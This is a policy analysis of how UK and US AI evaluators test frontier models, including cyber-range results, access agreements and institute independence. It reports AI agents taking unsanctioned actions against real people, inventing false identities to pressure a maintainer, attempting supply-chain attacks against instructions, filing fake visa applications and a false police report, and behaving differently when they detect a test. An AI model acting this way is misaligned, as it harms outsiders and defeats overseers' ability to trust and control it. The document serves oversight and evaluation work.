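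Regulators would most like to see zero successes, but it is easy to read too much into that result. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

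### When a model always succeeds

The results from the institute's latest range, Zero Energy, were so lopsided that sample size hardly matters. The institute spent five months building the range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December the institute announced that two such models had solved it.

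According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated fault cut one short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. The British institute could easily afford that for one model and one range, but not for every combination of model, range and setting it might want to test.

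The main doubts about this test concern its design. An error in the range's router let the models reach protected systems from the start, so they began further inside the network than the institute had intended, though without login details. The models' safeguards were off. The range had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and it used no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

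Most of these flaws made the range easier than a real network, but the institute thinks its results understate what the models can do, because a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the score. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the ability of frontier models had risen sharply since April, but would have little basis for quoting a success rate against any actual company.

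### Agents on the open internet

Cyber ranges test what a model can do when told to attack. Institutes also want to know whether models misbehave unprompted, and the British institute found some of its most striking evidence on this by accident.

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped the runs within an hour. They then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

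In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Turning these counts into rates of 21% and 3% with Wilson intervals would be a mistake, because the Wilson formula assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

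The set-up also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems off limits. However, the institute had given no specific instruction against using the open internet in this way or deceiving people, because it had not thought one necessary.

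The agents were poorly contained. They had open internet access and no filters, and the programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Poor containment explains less well why agents invented false identities, which the task did not require, or why some went outside the intended scope when they already had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

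The incident shows that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but not how common it is. Publicly sold products may not behave the same way, because the institute had removed protections that customers cannot remove. The institute has since added tighter network controls, live monitoring of tests and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

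### A simulated supply chain

The Mythos 5 agent had attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target through software that the target uses. The institute then studied the same behaviour where it could hurt nobody. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested OpenAI's models for it, including GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

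The researchers used an automated pipeline to write 100 scenarios. In each, the model had to solve a difficult hacking challenge and was given a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. There was no real network, so a second language model made up a realistic response to each command. The researchers ran each scenario five times and recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider.

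GPT-6 Astra completed the attack and delivered malicious code in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of scenarios, never did. Running 100 scenarios five times each gives about 500 runs, so chance affects this comparison much less than it would affect one based on ten runs.

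The researchers took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The Wilson intervals, about 39% to 65% and 3% to 19%, do not overlap, but the true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the five runs of each scenario resemble each other. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on the model's instructions as well as the model. A regulator could reasonably tell operators to state the limits of a task explicitly, but could not rely on that alone.

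In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. Every request received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A company that relies on its agents to ask first would need a person to answer their requests.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in ordinary browsing and office work. Both findings may well be correct, because one model can be more careful than another with a customer's files and more reckless in a hacking contest that it cannot win. A regulator who wants to know which of the two is safer therefore has to specify the setting. The company also acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*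 (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### How a mandate shapes a test

Under its June 2025 instructions, the American centre is to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. In July 2026 it joined the British institute in a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI, they found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. This comparison between countries fits the centre's mandate.

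In the same month the British institute published its own study, which measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how soon anyone with enough computers will have an ability that only a few companies control today, which matters more for planning defences than which country leads.

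The American centre's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models went beyond safety in the narrow sense. It compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models, and measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The British institute would be unlikely to run that last test, because its government has told it not to focus on freedom of speech.

With American developers, the centre works more like a consultant. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre's experts found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a trick that misleads the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI presents the exercise as an example of outside testers helping it find and fix weaknesses.

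None of this makes the Kimi K3 finding wrong, but a regulator could not infer from a ranking "behind the American frontier" that the model is harmless. A model could trail the leaders in July 2026 and still be more capable than any model that existed at the start of the year.

### Short windows

Developers often give an institute a few weeks at most with an unreleased model, and the American scheme allows no more than 30 days. Evaluators can complete runs in a simulated network in that time because they can start many at once. They do not have time to design a new simulated network, and usually not enough to recruit novices for a study and supervise them in a laboratory. The first results on a new model therefore tend to come from tests that evaluators designed for earlier models.

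The British institute has responded mainly with automation. Its publicly released tool, optstop, keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where more runs would add little. The pipeline that produced the 100 supply-chain scenarios serves the same purpose. The institute also labels some early findings as preliminary. These measures are sensible, but they help most with dangers that someone has already seen. The summer's incidents prompted the supply-chain test, and the institute concedes that spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models is still an "urgent and open technical question".

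### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The test can overstate the danger if the model treats its targets as fake and attacks where it would otherwise hold back. It can also understate the danger, because a model may behave well only when its conduct appears to be under test.

Both problems appeared in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), for which the institute ran its supply-chain scenarios on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Anthropic's later models tried to deliver malicious code far less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. They also recognised the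 purpose of the test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as people intend) in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or only better at recognising tests.

The institute has tried to make its simulations more convincing. It gave the model that simulates the network simple tools for details it tended to get wrong, and let it go back and correct mistakes the tested model noticed. It also counts how often models express suspicion, and it left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because the model was too suspicious for the results to be meaningful. The institute probably can't disguise its tests completely. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) had worked out the name of the organisation running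 the sandbox.

Asking models about their values does not reliably show how they will act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with simulated responses and added notes saying that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked separately, six of seven models acknowledged that an attack would harm someone, but they often continued it when they resumed the task. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added an explicit order not to attack.

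The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. This is also the right default for regulators, because some models voice the same suspicion in ordinary use. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a simulation deserves much less weight.

### Results that expire

AISI received the two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, under the same name. In May, the institute noted that its estimate of frontier capabilities can change with later iterations of the same model, even without a new release.

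If a model has taken over a network once, that version can do it, and no later test will change that. A finding that a model cannot do something is less secure, because the model might succeed with more computing power or better tools. Yet a developer would rely on this second kind of finding to argue that its product is safe.

The institute retests models, states which version it tested, and tracks trends across many models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The next two models exceeded both trends. The data behind these estimates are limited, since only six tasks were longer than eight hours and little more than a third of all tasks had human timings. A regulator can use the estimates to conclude that a result from last year is probably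 out of date, but not to predict when a model will cross a particular capability threshold.

### From a finding to a safety judgement

In the April report on Mythos Preview, the model took over a simulated company in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator that accepted every figure in the report would still need a threshold, a specified use, and the authority to set both before it could say whether the product is safe enough.

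The threshold is how much risk is too much, and the transcripts cannot show whether society should tolerate a 30% success rate on this range. The risk also depends on how the model is used, who can reach it and how well the likely victims defend themselves. The same skill lets a bank's staff find weaknesses before criminals do, and customers normally get a model with its safeguards on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* makes a sceptical argument along these lines, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence about harm, but a few months without a disaster is a small sample.

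At present, companies mostly set the thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concludes from its own investigation that the model meets the critical level for cyber risk, which OpenAI itself defined, and then decides which safeguards that level requires. The British institute sets no such threshold. The government said the institute's trends report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

Safety cases, the structured arguments that the institute has been developing, can connect the two kinds of statement. In 2024 the institute published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. A test result is one of several premises in such an argument, so a critic can accept the result and still dispute whether the cyber range resembled a real network, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the threshold was set correctly.

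Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a rule says that no model may finish a certain range in more than 5% of attempts. A model that finishes 3 of 10 clearly breaks the rule, since even the low end of its interval is 11%. A model that finishes 0 of 10 is harder to judge, because its true rate could be anything up to about 26%. If the developer must prove compliance, as a drug company must, the model stays off the market until testers have seen 59 failures without a success. If the regulator must prove a breach, the model goes on sale, because ten failures don't prove one.

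## Access to models: by agreement or by legal power

The British institute and the American centre get unreleased models for testing because developers agree to share them. The European Commission can demand access under the AI Act, but by early December 2026 it had not publicly done so. Outsiders can therefore judge compelled access only by its rules, while they have several years of experience by which to judge access by agreement.

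### What an evaluator can see

"Access" can mean anything from a customer's account to a copy of the model, and each kind answers different questions.

| Kind of access | What an evaluator can find with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get from the product, and how well its safeguards hold | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | How capable the model is in a dangerous field | How hard an outsider would find it to reach that capability |
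| Reasoning traces | Signs of why the model acted as it did | Whether the trace contains everything that influenced the model |
| Weights | Abilities that appear only after further training; the model's internal activity | What the company has done with the model in-house |
| Internal documents | Training methods, the company's own test results, past incidents | Anything the company failed to notice or write down |

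The public interface is enough for testing safeguards, since most attackers have to use it too. It is poor for measuring ability, because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. The British institute used models with their safeguards off for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Customers cannot get these versions, so the developer has to supply them.

A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes while it works through a task. Many developers show customers only a summary of it. In the simulated supply-chain tests, researchers learned from the traces that GPT-6 Astra had nearly always noticed that the network's responses were fabricated. Without the traces, they would have known how often the model attacked but much less about how to interpret that figure. But a trace can leave out things that influenced the model, so an innocent-looking one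 does not prove much.

An evaluator that has a model's weights can train the model further, which sometimes reveals abilities that prompting alone misses. It can also run the model on its own computers, which keeps secret questions about weapons off the developer's servers. But anyone who steals the weights has a full copy of the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns more generally that sensitive model details and cyber-threat data held in federal systems could attract attackers. Security is therefore a legitimate reason for developers to refuse to share weights, though they also have less legitimate reasons.

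Internal documents matter most for events inside the company. Anthropic found its three break-ins of the summer by reviewing its own test runs. An outside tester might never have learned of them, even with a perfect copy of the model.

### The British and American agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should help test their models before and after release. The British institute based its working arrangements on that understanding. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes them as voluntary agreements under which the major developers give the institute models before deployment, and it assesses their capabilities and risks. In 2024, for example, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

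Officials describe only in general terms what the companies have promised. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He did not claim that the institute sees every new model, so his statement could still be true if a company withheld one.

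The American agreements are a little better documented. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding and cover research on capabilities and ways to reduce risk.

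The timing may help explain why the companies signed. In the same week, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, with penalties for violations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the federal agreement and wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". The governor vetoed the bill a month later. The timing fits Araujo and colleagues' suggestion that companies cooperate partly to avoid stricter rules, although the memoranda have long outlasted the bill.

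The Congressional Research Service names two weaknesses of the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include all frontier companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements in 2026, which partly fixed the gap in coverage. The lack of transparency is harder to fix by agreement, because a company that does not want information about the tests published can decline to sign.

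A developer can end such an arrangement by no longer sending models. The memoranda create no legal obligation, so the American centre could not ask a court to enforce them. The British institute is in the same position under its voluntary agreements.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a second American route to unreleased models, and security agencies run it. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up. From a developer's point of view, it has four steps:

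1. The developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

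The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply. The period ends with the planned release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but does not specify what kind of access the developer should give, so a customer's account or a full set of weights would fit its wording. It also does not set out what happens if the government finds something alarming.

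The text is slightly ambiguous about who decides what. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold for designating a model, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read literally, the phrase refers to the threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, takes it to cover both the threshold and the decision on each model, and objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its errors. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since no public criteria exist. Publishing them would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

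The order as it stands gives NIST a small part. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the scheme, but the NSA's director need not consult NIST on the determination itself. The order does not mention the American centre. The centre's access therefore still depends on the memoranda, and a developer could cooperate fully with the NSA on hacking while giving the centre nothing on biology or loss of control.

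The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. The order therefore leaves the government's power to stop a release unchanged. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The framework nobody outside has read

Days before the framework's deadline of 1 August, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary as still uncertain. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework. An official said that the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’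 hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start to use the framework.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was unpublished on 10 September, and it still appears to have been unpublished in early December.

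Keeping the benchmark secret makes more sense than keeping the review procedure secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on published questions and criminals could use the questions as a list of things to try. Outsiders cannot learn whether a given model was reviewed, how long the review took, or whether any company has refused. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Nobody outside government can check for any of these problems because the framework is unpublished.

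Hess's question about whether the scheme is voluntary is hard to answer. On 26 June, before the framework existed, a developer other than Anthropic announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. The developer called this a "short-term step", according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. No law required the developer to comply. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could act against a company whose models worried it, and any developer would have taken that into account.

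### Washington's request to withhold models

In September 2026 the British institute's access came under pressure from the US government, which was not a party to the agreements. The first sign came when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic wrote at the time that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

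The Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received the model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham answered in general terms about the risks and uses of AI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. De Zoete made the same point in his letter to Parliament, and added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

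Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The British test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that explanation if American agencies had already finished testing the model.

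Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The evidence supports only one such model, Mythos 5.1, because a request about future models is a reason to expect more refusals but is not itself a refusal.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, at Imperial College London. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports him saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the laboratories "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and meetings at the United Nations in New York.

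The table separates what people have said on the record from what rests on anonymous sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release | Anthropic; the institute's director | Yes |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models | Two anonymous sources, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg | No |
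| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 *because of* the request | An inference in press reports | No |
| OpenAI withheld a model | Nobody | No |
| Washington reversed the request | The Telegraph, then Bloomberg | No |
| The institute can test the latest generation of models | Narayan | Yes |

*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, reports that OpenAI declined to comment and that Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. Neither company nor Trump's spokespeople immediately answered Reuters about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* in The Business Times. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, which may be why Narayan spoke of retaining access.

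Narayan named only one new model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so that test alone does not show that anything had changed. The institute's later study of Mythos 5's behaviour is better evidence. It includes results for Mythos 5.1, so the institute did eventually get the model, though probably too late to advise Anthropic before the first release.

The affair lasted little more than a month, and the institute may have lost early access to only one model. It still exposed a weakness that neither the institute nor the developers could fix. Both apparently wanted the arrangement to continue, but a third party's request was enough to suspend it. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the new understanding was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

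### Incident reports and the law behind them

A government may also learn about a dangerous model when something goes wrong and the developer reports it. The United States briefly had a related legal duty, under which Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) notes that the Commerce Department began collecting these reports, due before a model's release, in January 2024 and would not name the companies that had to file them. That September the department proposed a permanent rule, which would have covered red-teaming results for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*. The rule was not final when Trump revoked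 Biden's order in January 2025. The requirement gave the government reports about models but never a right to test them.

On 9 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting security incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty and not optional. Anthropic had just told the authorities that its test agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August, and had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The department processed none of the applications. Clayton demanded "immediate and full transparency" from the company, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

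RMF24 and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* note that the statement specified no penalties, and UA.News adds that it gave no means of checking compliance. Two events over the following days suggest that federal law did not yet impose the obligation the Force was asserting.

On 16 October the American centre, the NSA and CISA published their practices for handling incidents. Under these practices, developers should meet any legal reporting requirements that apply to them and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with the centre and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A day later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports. This suggests that the law did not already require it.

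Existing cybersecurity law does not fill the gap, because legislators wrote it for victims of attacks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes an ordinary cyber incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, from a *control incident*, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks limits its operator had set. The two can overlap, as at Hugging Face. But an agent that made an unauthorised payment or contacted a stranger would cause a control incident without necessarily breaking into anything. The agencies also exclude from control incidents cases where an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, so a developer would have to establish the cause before it knew which kind of report to make.

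Some existing law is marginally relevant. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, not a federal one. The Defense Production Act is the obvious federal precedent. Clayton's recommendations, due in February 2027, could include reviving its use or asking Congress for a more specific law.

Britain has made no more progress. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). In October Narayan said that the government was looking at ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses, in connection with a cybersecurity bill then before the House of Lords.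 Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that even this modest measure was only under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not to AI companies, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. If it did, a British hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not.

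### Which route gets more out of a developer

Agreements have provided access faster than legal powers have. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release without having to establish legal grounds. The European Commission must complete procedural steps before any evaluation, and it had announced no evaluations in its first four months of enforcement. Part of this delay comes from the design of the AI Act rather than from legal compulsion itself. A law could require developers to submit a model a fixed time before release, without negotiation.

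Legal powers allow deeper access on paper, but agreements have so far produced deeper access in practice. The Commission has the power to demand even a model's weights. The British institute has obtained reasoning traces and models without safeguards by asking for them, though whether companies have refused other requests is not public. An evaluator that needs a company's agreement for the next test also has a reason not to press too hard during the current one. The Congressional Research Service expects even the American scheme to expose companies to more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results, which could discourage some from taking part.

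Companies do volunteer sensitive findings. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies said that AI developers had recently told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. No evaluator had thought to demand those results, so a power to compel answers might never have produced them. But when OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information about the summer's incidents, the Commission found it insufficient and had to ask for more. A provider that gives the Commission false information risks a fine, whereas one that misleads a voluntary partner mainly risks its reputation. Neither route can produce information that the company itself lacks. Anthropic's agents sent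 the first of their visa applications in May, but the company discovered the incidents only in late September.

Legal requirements do not always last longer than voluntary agreements. In the United States, the binding reporting requirement of January 2024 lasted about a year, until a new president revoked the order behind it. The voluntary memoranda of August 2024 survived the same change of president, and OpenAI was still describing joint work with the American centre in September 2025. A president can revoke a duty that a predecessor created by order, but ending the AI Act's powers would take new EU legislation.

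A British statute would protect the institute's access if a developer changed its mind. It would offer less protection if the US government objected, because an American company would have to weigh its British duty against its own government's wishes or orders. The strongest penalty Parliament could attach is exclusion from the British market. That threat would have had no effect in the case of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not yet offering the model to anyone in Britain.

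## Independence from ministers and from companies

An evaluator that has obtained a model can still come under pressure over what to do with it. A minister may tell it which tests to run, and a developer may ask for milder wording in the report. An institute is independent to the extent that neither can decide what it finds or whether the public learns of it. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, but they can check five parts of it:

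- *The head.* Who appoints the director, and who can dismiss them, on what grounds?
- *The budget.* Who sets it, and could they cut it after an unwelcome finding?
- *The tests.* Who chooses which models to test, and for what?
- *Publication.* Who can stop, delay or edit a report?
- *The staff.* Who employed them before, who is likely to employ them next, and do they own shares in a company they test?

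Protecting an evaluator from pressure by either ministers or companies can expose it more to the other. The British institute is publicly funded and so has no commercial conflicts of interest, as Mint points out, whereas a private auditor depends on fees from the companies it checks. But public funding also exposes the institute to pressure from ministers.

### Who leads the American centre

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a year after her appointment and just over two weeks after Donald Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose testing agreements she had overseen. New presidents usually bring in new people, so her departure is weak evidence of interference, weaker than the events of 2026.

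In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then replaced him within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, gives much the same account. In the department's version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it selected Chris Fall, an energy official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

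Both versions may describe the same few days. They differ mainly over who made the decision, and the department's account does not rule out a request from the White House. There was a motive for such a request, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns, who would have overseen tests of a company he had only recently left. But he had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports mention only Anthropic as the problem.

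Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks", but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

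A vacancy weakens an institute even if nobody intends it to. Raman has the rest of NIST to run, and the staff have no director whose main job is to defend their findings. Any candidate for the post will also know what happened to Burns.

### The pause in public reports

In June 2026 officials in the Trump administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. The centre could still test models and share results inside government. A month earlier, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

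The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could teach others to do it. But it justifies removing only the dangerous details. A general pause also withholds the headline results, which the British institute was still publishing.

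The pause was also only partial. On 8 July the centre published a 21-page report on a Chinese model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint study of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST has also kept publishing guidance from the centre, including the autumn's practices on incidents. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The public mainly lost information about how American models perform, since both July reports concerned Chinese ones.

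Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the centre was to test such models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results "as appropriate". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August that the latest evaluations no longer included these tests. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the deleted web page and the block on reports, and set a deadline of 1 September. His letter is good evidence of what Congress wanted to know, but poor evidence that the White House ousted Fall, because Khanna took that claim from the press.

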